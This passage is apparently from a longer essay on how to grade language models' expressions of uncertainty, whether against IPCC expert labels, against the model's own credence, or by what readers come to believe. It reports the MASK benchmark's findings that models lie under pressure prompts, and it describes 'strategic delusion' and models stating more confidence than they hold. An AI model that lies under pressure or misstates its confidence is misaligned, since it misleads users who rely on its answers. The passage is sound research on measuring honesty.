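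The exclusive reading is the better default for a test meant to find overclaiming, and the penalties just above its upper limit are small enough to allow for doubt about the intended meaning. A careful grader would report results under both readings. If two models swap ranks between the readings, their order depends on how one word is interpreted. These range penalties are illustrations, since no published evaluation has tested them on language models.

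Under both readings, squared distances penalize differences near certainty too lightly. For example, the finding on hot extremes is virtually certain, meaning at least 99%. A model that gives it 95% implies at least five times the chance of error that the experts allow, yet loses only 0.0016. A logarithmic penalty would be much more sensitive to such differences.

Another difficulty is that the derivation above treats q as the probability that a claim is true, which the IPCC's ranges may not measure. Dethier shows that some IPCC likelihoods are based on classical statistics, where a 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value nine times in ten. Others are based on Bayesian statistics, where 90% is the probability that the value lies in the interval, given the evidence and some starting assumptions. The warming estimate pools both kinds. Dethier concludes that a likelihood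 term expresses how compatible a finding is with the evidence, according to the best method available, and isn't anybody's credence. The distance between p and q still measures how far a model departs from the assessment, but calling it an expected loss also requires assuming that the IPCC's number is close to a real probability.

### Confidence levels as ordered steps

Confidence levels have an order but no numbers, so a grader can't subtract one from another. A natural alternative is to have the model choose among the levels, or divide a total weight of 1 between them, and compare its choice with the expert label. The ranked probability score, or RPS, does this for ordered categories. With K levels, it is

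RPS = (P₁ − Y₁)² + (P₂ − Y₂)² + … + (Pₖ₋₁ − Yₖ₋₁)², with k = K,

where each P is the total weight the model puts on that level and all lower ones. The matching Y is 1 if the expert label is at that level or lower, and 0 if it is higher. A lower score is better.

Suppose the levels are low, medium, high and very high, and the experts chose "medium". The three values of Y are then 0, 1 and 1. If the model puts all its weight on "high", its running totals are 0, 0 and 1. They differ from the experts' values only in the second place, so the RPS is 1. If the model puts all its weight on "very high", the totals are 0, 0 and 0, which differ in two places, so the RPS is 2. The ordinary Brier score for several categories, which adds up the squared error on each category separately, is 2 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how far the model's level is from the experts'.

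| Model's weights, expert label "medium" | RPS | Multi-class Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All on medium | 0 | 0 |
| All on low | 1 | 2 |
| All on high | 1 | 2 |
| All on very high | 2 | 2 |
| Half on medium, half on high | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A quarter on each level | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, used the RPS in this way. They took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose authors rate confidence on these four levels, and gave them to 19 open models as multiple-choice questions. They then scored the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters against the expert label. They preferred the RPS because the Brier score treats all mistakes as equally wrong. Some authors, including Galdran (2023) in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*,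 divide the RPS by K − 1 to keep it between 0 and 1, which turns the scores of 1 and 2 into one third and two thirds.

When a model puts all its weight on a single level, the RPS is the number of steps between that level and the expert's. It therefore treats the step from medium to high as equal to the step from high to very high, although the IPCC's guidance doesn't specify this. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) recommends the score for categories that can be ranked but have no known distances between them, yet adding up the terms imposes some spacing. A grader who thinks one step matters more can multiply its term by a larger number. The score remains proper because each term is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the label is "medium" or lower.

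Galdran objects that the RPS penalty grows only in proportion to distance, whereas graders of medical images usually want distant errors penalised much more heavily. The RPS also favours symmetrical guesses. With three classes and the middle one correct, weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 score better than weights of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, even though the second set puts more on the right answer. Galdran's replacement adds up the absolute differences and squares the total, so errors of one and two steps receive penalties of 1 and 4 before scaling. On images of eye disease and heart disease, it identified the worst predictions slightly better than the RPS did.

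But the replacement is not a proper score. Suppose a model's estimate gives three levels equal probability. Its expected loss before scaling is 0.81 if it reports a third on each, but only 0.67 if it reports certainty in the middle level. A rule meant to reward well-judged confidence shouldn't reward false certainty, so the plain RPS is safer wherever the model reports weights.

Wheatcroft argues that sensitivity to distance has no value. In simulated tests on football matches, the logarithmic score identified the true forecast faster than the Brier score or the RPS. This is a good argument when the outcome is a chance event and the goal is to find the forecaster who knows the odds. But grading against an expert label is meant to measure how far the confidence an answer conveys is from the experts' confidence. If the experts have medium confidence, an answer that conveys very high confidence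 misleads the reader more than one that conveys high confidence.

The RPS is a proper score for predicting the label, so a model that doesn't know which level the IPCC chose does best by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each level. But someone who asks a chatbot about the climate three million years ago sees only an answer that sounds more or less confident. A grader has to decide which level that answer corresponds to before applying any formula.

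### The withdrawn percentages

The IPCC once attached numbers to its confidence levels. Under its 2005 guidance, very high confidence meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, high about 8 in 10, medium about 5 in 10, low about 2 in 10, and very low less than 1 in 10. Using these numbers as q would be a convenient way to score every label with the Brier formula.

Some of the statements to which authors attached numbers were too vague for the numbers to mean much. The InterAcademy Council examined 71 conclusions about future impacts in one summary of the Fourth Assessment Report and found that many gave neither a period nor a climate scenario. One, given high confidence, was that summer rain in Central and Eastern Europe would decrease, heatwaves would raise health risks and peatland fires would become more frequent. The council remarked that such an imprecise statement may well have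 an 80% chance of being true under some set of circumstances. Another conclusion, also given high confidence, was that farm yields in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The words "up to" arguably make that certain to be true, so the number attached to the label meant very little. The label also suggested strong evidence, but the conclusion rested on a small number of unpublished studies.

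The council recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC kept the five terms but dropped the numbers, as *Annex A* to its 2010 guidance explains. The fifth and sixth reports used the new system, so a grader who converts "high confidence" from 2021 into 80% is using an estimate that the report's authors didn't make.

The old numbers also lead to conclusions that the authors would reject. If medium confidence meant 50%, the IPCC would be presenting the finding about three million years ago as just as likely to be false as true. If low confidence meant 20%, every low-confidence finding would have an 80% chance of being false, so its denial would count as high confidence on the old scale. The present guidance rules out inferring high confidence in a finding's denial from low confidence in the finding.

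Bradley and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two ideas with a coin. In one group, all the experts who examine it agree that the chance of heads is one half. A second group is evenly divided between experts who are sure of heads and experts who are sure of tails. Someone who had to give a single probability of heads might say 50% in both cases, but would be much more confident in that number in the first case. Medium confidence lies somewhere between these extremes, whatever the number is.

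A grader who has only the model's percentages can still check their order. Koneru and colleagues expect a well-behaved model to express more confidence in claims labelled "very high" than in claims labelled "medium". The grader could pair claims from the two groups and count how often the model gives the "very high" claim the higher percentage. This requires no information about the experts' confidence beyond the labels, but it can't show whether the model's percentages are too high or too low overall.

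### Should overclaiming cost more?

Much work on exaggeration measures only overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026), for example, scores how far claims in scientific papers overstate their evidence. A model graded only on overstatement could do well by hedging everything, including the finding that heatwaves have become more common. Current models do underclaim. Igoe and colleagues found that models gave biological hypotheses probabilities that were too low. Any test therefore needs to penalize both overstatement and understatement.

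Whether graders should penalize overclaiming and underclaiming equally depends on what the reader will do. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that assessment authors can word findings to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that each choice involves a tradeoff. The same is true of models' answers. A reader may under-prepare if a model overclaims certainty that warming will stay below 5°C, or if it underclaims certainty about heatwaves. Since the harm is similar, there is little basis for a rule that overclaiming is always worse.

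The wording of a claim can also affect the score. Suppose the experts give 95% to warming below 5°C and 5% to warming above it, while a model gives 99% and 1%. The model is above the experts on the first statement and below them on the second, though both of its figures express the same belief. A grader who penalizes being above the reference more heavily would give that belief two different scores. Measuring certainty by distance from 50% avoids this, because both of the model's figures are further from 50% than the experts' and so both count as overclaiming. If the model is on the other side of 50% from the experts, its answer contradicts theirs on the direction of the finding, which is worse than a misjudged hedge and should be a separate category.

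A grader who wants unequal penalties has to apply them to the gap between the model's figure and the expert label. If the grader triples the penalty for exceeding the expert figure, a model that knows the figure still does best by matching it. If the grader instead scores against outcomes and triples the Brier loss whenever a claim proves false, a model gets its best expected score on a claim with a 78% chance of being true by reporting 54%, so it would learn to understate the probability of nearly every claim.

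Some distortion remains when the model is unsure of the label. Suppose it thinks "likely" and "very likely" are equally probable, and the grader scores these as 78% and 95%. With equal penalties, its best answer is the midpoint, 86.5%. If overclaiming is penalized three times as heavily, its best answer falls to about 82%. That lower answer may be acceptable for medical advice, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Publishing separate averages for overclaiming and underclaiming shows both kinds of error and lets readers apply their own weights. These weightings are also illustrations, with no published test on expert-labelled claims.

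### Answers that leave uncertainty out

A flat answer gives no percentage or confidence level, so the grader has to decide what it conveys. If the grader treats it as 100%, its avoidable Brier loss on a "likely" finding with q at 0.78 is 0.0484. The range penalty is 0.01 on the exclusive reading and zero on the nested one. The nearest equivalent on the confidence scale is "very high", which gives an RPS of 2 when the experts chose "medium".

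IPCC practice gives some support for treating a claim without qualifiers as certain, since IPCC authors may drop all qualifiers only when evidence and understanding are overwhelming. But chatbot users have never agreed to that convention. Scientists also often write without hedges. *RIGOURATE* found mostly confident language in the claims it examined, with fewer than 5% worded as conditional or as mere suggestions. Readers may have learned to discount unhedged sentences somewhat. Equating such a sentence with 100% confidence is a claim about what readers believe, so it needs evidence from readers.

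*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which an automated auditor searches for topics on which a model states disputed claims as settled fact. A program counts the hedging words in each reply, and a disputed claim with no hedges counts as overconfident. The auditor is not allowed to tell the model to sound certain, so any missing hedges reflect the model's own tendencies. The method detects missing hedges but not hedges of the wrong strength. For example, a reply that calls a medium-confidence finding "almost certainly" true might pass because it contains a qualifier.

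A grader could also leave flat answers out of the confidence score and report how many there were. By itself, this would let a model avoid every penalty by never expressing doubt. It works better with a rule adapted from the assessments, which let authors omit the confidence level from a likelihood statement when confidence is high or very high. The grader could accept a flat answer where the experts state a fact or have very high confidence, and count it as overclaiming where they have medium or low confidence. Under this rule, the sentence about human influence on the climate would pass and the one about three million years ago would be penalised. For findings with high confidence, a grader could test whether accepting flat answers changes the ranking of models. No published evaluation has tested this rule either.

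An expert confidence label applies only to the claim the experts assessed. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) counts a claim as overclaiming if it overstates scope, exclusivity or certainty. If the experts find that hot extremes have increased over most land and a model says "everywhere", the model has changed the scope of the finding. A grader should mark this as a content error before scoring the model's confidence, because no hedge would make the two claims comparable.

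### Deference and evidence

The main objection in principle is that this method rewards deference. A model can get full marks by memorising the IPCC's labels without understanding any of the science, and it loses marks if it reports a real flaw in the assessment. Committees have been wrong before, and penalising disagreement could train models to repeat official opinion.

Defenders reply that grading is meant to target the state of the evidence, and that the expert label is only a way to measure it. Dethier's account of likelihood terms fits this reply well. If such a term describes how well present evidence supports a finding, a model can agree with it by weighing the same evidence, without deferring to the experts. On this view, a label also loses its authority when the evidence changes, so graders should withdraw or update any label that important new research has overtaken.

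The target still depends on judgement. The IPCC's authors decide which statistical method is best and how far to discount its results, and another competent team might decide differently. That is a reason to penalise small disagreements lightly, as squared distances and the RPS both do. A reasonable reading of the evidence could put a model's answer one step away from the experts' assessment, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of three steps on many findings.

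A test can also help separate memory from judgement. Koneru and colleagues gave models each claim in four versions: alone, with a description of the evidence, with the research gaps added, and with the experts' explanation of their confidence. A model may get the bare claim right from memory, and the last version largely gives the answer away. The middle two versions come closest to testing whether a model can judge the strength of the evidence it is given, though a model that has memorised the label could still answer from memory.

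A model graded this way can still disagree openly with the experts. It can report that the IPCC has medium confidence in a date, then add that it gives the date a higher probability itself and explain why. The grader can check the first statement against the assessment, but can't use the assessment to tell whether the model's statement of its own credence is sincere.

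## Grading against the model's own confidence

To tell whether a model is sincere about its confidence, a grader has to compare the model's answer with the confidence it actually has. People usually judge honesty this way. A witness who says she is fairly sure the car was blue is honest if she is in fact fairly sure, even if the car was green. If she is only fairly sure but swears she is certain, she misleads the court about her confidence, even if the car was blue.

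By this standard, a model that has a credence of 60% and conveys 60% is wrong but not dishonest if the evidence supports 95%. It misjudged the evidence but reported its confidence accurately, so a grader who marks down its wording has misidentified the error. A developer who acts on that grade may train the model to sound more confident without improving its understanding of the science.

The standard also works for claims that have neither a known outcome nor an expert label, such as claims about a question that arose after the last assessment. A reader has only the model's judgement to go on for these claims and needs to know how firm it is. Where a label does exist, the standard does not penalise a model for expressing doubt about it if that doubt matches the model's own confidence.

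### Honest, truthful and undeluded

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines three properties that people often confuse. An AI system is honest if it believes everything it states, truthful if everything it states is true, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still make false statements if it is badly informed.

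Evans and colleagues argue against enforcing honesty alone. It is unclear what counts as a belief in an AI system, and a developer could evade the rule by building a system that nobody can interpret. Responsibility for a falsehood can also be hard to assign in a large system, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. Their most distinctive objection is that a system trained both to make a false statement and to be honest can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. They would instead require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

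These are strong objections to using honesty as the only rule for AI systems. They matter less to a grader who also checks accuracy, because a deluded model will fail that check. But strategic delusion is a danger when developers train on the grade. If a model conveys 95% confidence in a claim but has a credence of 60%, training can close the gap by making the wording less confident or by raising the credence, and only the change in wording would be an improvement.

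### Measuring lies separately from errors

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that scores honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers then use neutral prompts to ask about the same proposition three times, adding two questions about related details if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

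Another language model converts each response into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. The tested model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the truth. The automated verdicts matched the researchers' own on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the test, including requests for invented statistics and invitations to stand by an earlier falsehood.

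The study tested thirty models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The most capable models generally had accurate beliefs in over 70% of cases, so ignorance doesn't explain the lies. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the test's results 83.6% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may account for part of the negative correlation with honesty, because smaller models give inconsistent neutral answers more often, and a model without a consistent belief can't count as lying.

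Evasion doesn't count as lying either, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score. No model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore have evaded, refused or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27% of cases.

MASK shows that a grader can separate honesty from accuracy, but it can't detect overclaiming because it records which side of a proposition a model takes, not how firmly. If a model has 60% credence in a claim but declares it certain, MASK counts the model as having stated its belief. If the model only says that "some people say" the claim is true, MASK counts the answer as an evasion. Ren and colleagues also left out widely debated questions, where expressing the right amount of doubt matters most.

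### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks for calibrated uncertainty grounded in evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has".

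The request for calibrated uncertainty concerns the credence itself, and the request about conveying beliefs concerns how Claude expresses it. A model that reports 60% because its credence is 60%, when the evidence supports 95%, expresses its belief accurately but is poorly calibrated. Neither request makes agreement with an official body the goal, though a model that reasons well will usually agree with a careful assessment. Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason, and considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people at once.

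In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This, too, refers to the model's own state of knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

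Both documents state aims, and Anthropic warns in its preface that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests for how well its models follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. To test whether a model meets the specific aim of conveying no more or less confidence than it has, a grader first needs an estimate of that confidence.

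### Estimating a model's credence

Nobody can read a credence directly from a language model. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good method for ascribing beliefs to an AI system would predict what the system does when it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. The available methods only partly meet these conditions.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses another language model to check whether each new response contradicts a given sentence in the original response. If 5 of 20 responses contradict it, the estimated confidence is 75%. A response that never mentions the sentence's claim raises the estimate, because it is counted as not contradicting the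 sentence.

Agreement can also be high when credence is modest. Suppose a model has a credence of 60% in a claim, and all 20 of its responses describe the claim as "somewhat more likely than not". No response contradicts another, so the estimated confidence is 100%. That is fair for the hedged sentence but far too high for the claim itself. A model that has memorised a sentence from an IPCC report may also repeat it every time, regardless of how it would weigh the evidence. Training on this measure would encourage a version of strategic delusion, since a model could raise its estimated confidence just by repeating itself more.

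Using token probabilities avoids the repetition. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, a grader can read the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. Rescaling can hide how much probability the model gave to other continuations, such as a refusal or a hedge. If the model gives 12% to "true", 8% to "false" and 80% to other continuations, the rescaled figure for "true" is 60%. In ordinary prose, the probability is also split among different wordings of the same claim, so a low figure may reflect only the choice of words. Many companies also don't release these probabilities for their best models.

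Researchers with access to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a claim) can also fit a probe, a small statistical model that turns those activations into a probability. A probe fitted to claims already marked true or false learns to predict truth, but it may rely on information that the model doesn't use when it answers. Its output would then be a poor guide to what the model will do, and so a doubtful measure of belief. The probe may also fail on topics unlike those in its training examples.

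The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but the reply is itself a statement of confidence, and the grader wants to check whether such statements are sincere.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and stated percentages. If the signals differ, they can't all equal the model's credence, and this ranking doesn't settle which one does, because it measures how well each signal matches accuracy. Terranova and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the two internal signals (token probabilities and repeated sampling) less calibrated and the two verbal ones more so. Instruction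 tuning therefore changes both the internal and the verbal confidence that a test of faithful expression compares.

Given these weaknesses, a grader should use at least two methods and put less weight on any claim where they disagree.

### Whether hedges follow credence

In 2024, Yona and colleagues introduced the approach that later tests of faithful expression have followed. They estimated a model's confidence from agreement across repeated responses, rated how decisive its wording would seem to people, and compared the two. Terranova and colleagues cite that work as evidence that models' hedges do not reliably match their internal confidence. The original method relies on repeated responses containing the same number of assertions in the same order, which is rare in free text. Liu and Cohan's sentence-by-sentence check doesn't rely on this.

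If a model writes "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 80%, the word is still informative to anyone who knows this, even though most people would take it to mean less. Liu and Cohan tested whether models use hedges this consistently, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's estimated confidence over all the sentences that contained it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 90%, 70% and 50%, its average is 70%. They then measured how far this average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

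| Model | Average error, same question set | Average error, different question set | Spread between phrases | Rank correlation across sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

A dictionary built from one set of questions predicts GPT-5's confidence to within about 11 percentage points on similar questions, but is off by an average of 26 points on different ones. The same phrase also tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where GPT-5 was more accurate, so "I think" indicated higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

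The spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' averages divided by their mean. It is small for every model, so different hedges go with similar levels of confidence. The small spread partly explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors in the table. If every phrase has nearly the same average, that average predicts new cases well, but the choice of phrase conveys almost nothing about the model's confidence.

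The rank correlations look better, since most models order their phrases similarly from one set to another. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed for one small model. So for most models, whether they hedge is more informative than which hedge they use. The IPCC's scales require finer distinctions, such as between "likely" and "very likely".

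These results depend on using repeated sampling to measure a model's confidence. If that measure is inaccurate, the hedges may be more faithful than they appear. The models were also instructed to answer briefly and use at most one hedge per sentence, so they may hedge differently in ordinary conversation.

### When the experts say 95% and the model's credence is 60%

Suppose an expert panel gives a claim a 95% probability, a model's credence in it is 60%, and a user asks the model how likely the claim is. The table compares two answers the model could give in its own voice.

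| Answer | Squared gap from the model's credence | Squared gap from the expert figure | Expected Brier score if 95% is right | Expected Brier score if 60% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.1700 | 0.2400 |

If the panel is right, the insincere answer serves the user better. A grader who uses only the expert figure will give it full marks and never notice that the model has misreported its credence. To see why, let e be the confidence the answer expresses, c the model's credence and q the experts' probability. Then

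e − q = (e − c) + (c − q).

The first bracket is the error in expression and the second is the error in judgement. For the answer of 95%, the errors are +35 and −35 points, so they cancel. For the answer of 60%, they are 0 and −35. The cancellation is unreliable, because a model that habitually adds 35 points to its credence would also report a credence of 60% as 95% on a claim where the experts had said 60%.

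The model can avoid the choice by reporting both figures. It might say that the panel puts the claim at 95%, but that its own estimate is nearer 60% because several of the main studies share the same data. A grader with an estimate of the model's credence can check both figures, and both are accurate reports. The user can also investigate the reason for the difference. But reporting both figures doesn't make the model's forecast more accurate. If the panel is right, the model's 60% still has an expected Brier score of 0.17, and the user still has to decide which number to act on.

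A model that doubts a panel's estimate can honestly report it without mentioning that doubt only in answer to some questions. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the framework is clear from context. Similarly, a model asked what probability the panel gave can just say 95%. But if the user asks how likely the claim is, and the model replies only that the panel says 95%, most people would assume that the model agrees. The constitution rules out such misleading implications, even when each statement is true.

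### If the model learns what the experts think

A reasonable model that starts at 60% should move its confidence towards 95% when it learns the panel's rating, because the rating is evidence, often much stronger than anything else the model has. That update would remove most of the conflict between honesty and agreement with experts.

Bayes' rule gives how much the model should change its credence. A credence of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the claim. The model multiplies these odds by how many times more likely a 95% rating from the panel would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

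| How many times more likely the rating is if the claim is true | Model's new credence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 19 | 97% |

A ratio of 19 would take someone who began at 50% to 95%. The model ends up slightly higher because the calculation treats the model's earlier evidence as independent of the panel's. If the model had read only studies that the panel also read, the calculation would count them twice, and the model should instead move to about 95%.

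The model could stay at 60% only if it treated the rating as uninformative or had already taken it into account. If it had already taken it into account, then with a ratio of 19, its credence before the rating must have been about 7%. A model that started with so much doubt should be able to give a specific reason for it, such as evidence published after the assessment. If it can't, its 60% more likely reflects a failure to recall or weigh the assessment than a considered disagreement.

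The reply therefore succeeds for most claims, provided the model knows the assessment and adjusts its credence appropriately. A language model may not do either. A grader can put the assessment in the prompt and measure the model's credence again, but must then collect the answer with the assessment in the prompt too. Otherwise, a model that changes its credence after reading the assessment will look dishonest. Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that cite new evidence because a model might reasonably change its belief in response. If the model's credence stays at 60% after it reads the assessment, an answer of 60% still gets full marks for honesty, so the grader must compare the answer with the experts' confidence or the outcome to detect the poor judgement.

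Bayes' rule also needs a probability from the experts, which a confidence level doesn't supply. If a model's credence in the date of 3 million years is 98%, there is no formula for how far the IPCC's medium confidence should move that credence.

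## Grading by what readers come to believe

Suppose a model answers a question about future heatwaves by repeating the IPCC's well-supported statement that they will very likely become more frequent, and the model's own credence is above 90%. The answer does well when graded against the truth, the experts' label or the model's own confidence. But a reader who takes "very likely" to mean two chances in three will still be less certain than the experts are.

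The argument for grading readers' beliefs is that an answer does harm only through what it leads people, such as the planners of a sea wall, to believe. On this view, the correct strength of a phrase depends on its effect on readers, and an answer is good if it leaves them about as sure as the evidence warrants. A model that copies the IPCC's wording exactly can still fail if readers end up too sure or not sure enough.

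A grader who takes this view still has to compare a probability with the outcome or an expert label, but uses the reader's probability instead of the one in the answer. If the experts give a claim a probability of q and the reader ends up at r, the avoidable Brier loss is (r − q)².

### How people read the IPCC's likelihood terms

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors intended. One group saw only the sentences. Another could also open the IPCC's table, which gives a numerical range for each probability term, at any time. The rest saw a range beside the term in the sentence, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one inside it.

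| Term | Official range in 2007 | Median reading, words only (with or without the table) | Median reading, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Psychologists call this pattern regressive, because readers' interpretations of the terms shift towards 50%. It is strongest at the low end. When the text gave no numbers, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". At the high end, the median reading was close to the official range, but a quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%.

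Having the table available helped only a little. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities the authors might have meant. For "very likely", this whole span fell inside the official range for 6% of readers who had the table and 3% of those who didn't. This test is strict, since a reader who answers "88 to 95%" fails it.

Some of the shift towards 50% may come from the slider. "Very likely" covers the top tenth of the scale, so a careless reader can overshoot by at most ten points but undershoot by ninety, and random errors move the average towards the middle. This is a poor explanation for a median of 33% on "very unlikely", because a few extreme answers affect a median less than an average. The researchers had also reworded four sentences to balance the terms, which produced double negatives such as a claim that heatwaves are very unlikely not to become more frequent.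 That might have confused people, though Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term.

The pattern held up in larger samples. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the team found it again in 2012 among a nationally representative sample of Americans, and the public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%. A 2014 survey then covered 24 countries, with 25 samples in 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

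It is less clear whether politics affects the readings. In the 2012 survey, readings varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change, and those who believed more strongly in climate change read predictions of it as more probable. The 2009 study had found no consistent link of this kind. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) also found none among 196 American online workers and 198 British students. These readers were more accurate than those in the earlier studies. They could click to see the IPCC's definitions, and 65% of the Americans and 44% of the students placed "very unlikely" inside its official range. The size of the misreading therefore varies a good deal between samples.

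Readers' prior views can make the grade unfair. The slider asks what the authors meant, so it measures perceived confidence. A sceptic can take "very likely" to mean 95% and still think the authors are wrong. If the grade depends on the reader's final belief, the model loses points for that reader's distrust of climate scientists, which it may be unable to change with any wording. Perceived confidence is a fairer test of the wording, but it is less directly related to the harm that motivates this kind of grading.

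All these studies tested likelihood terms. "Medium confidence" has no official number, so a similar study of confidence levels couldn't check people's numerical estimates of it against an official value. It could test whether people put the five levels in the right order and whether they mistake medium confidence for even odds. Such misunderstandings matter for grading because a model that repeats "low confidence" correctly may still leave readers thinking the finding is probably false.

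### Wording that changes decisions

The IPCC's terms for low probabilities are negative, such as "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues compared them with positive phrases such as "a small probability". People read the two versions as roughly the same probability, except that British students gave a higher figure to "evenly likely" than to "about as likely as not". But the negative phrases seemed to fit better with reasons why an event would not happen, which suggests that they draw attention to the possibility that it won't.

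To test whether this affects decisions, the researchers had 55 people play a landslide expert who reads a forecast and decides whether to evacuate. Players gained 20 points for a correct evacuation, lost 5 for a needless one, and lost 50 for staying put before a landslide, so evacuating was the better choice whenever the chance of a landslide was above one in fifteen. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions with the negative phrases and 6% with the positive ones. They evacuated needlessly in 17% of decisions with the negative phrases and 31% with the positive ones. Players therefore made more mistakes with the positive phrases, but they still earned more points because failing to evacuate before a landslide carried a much larger penalty. If the penalty for needless evacuations had been larger, they could have scored higher with the negative phrases.

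A grader who asks readers only for a probability would score "unlikely" and "a small probability" the same and miss this effect. Grading readers' decisions would catch it, but the result would depend on the losses the test assigns to each choice.

The event being described also affects how people read a probability term. Budescu and colleagues cite Patt and Schrag (2003), who found that the meaning people give probability words depends on how severe the outcome is. In Budescu and colleagues' own data, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights than in one about a precise 4-metre rise in sea level. A grader therefore can't measure each word's reading once and apply it to every claim.

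### What people take from a model's answer

In the studies above, readers knew that scientists had written the sentences. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with answers and explanations from the language models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgements with the models' confidence, taken from token probabilities.

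People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions probably exaggerates this result. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63% correctly, and someone used to better performance would guess too high.

That doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a model's confidence was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These are older models, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds a similar range, mostly 70 to 85%, for models' confidence on realistic factual questions.

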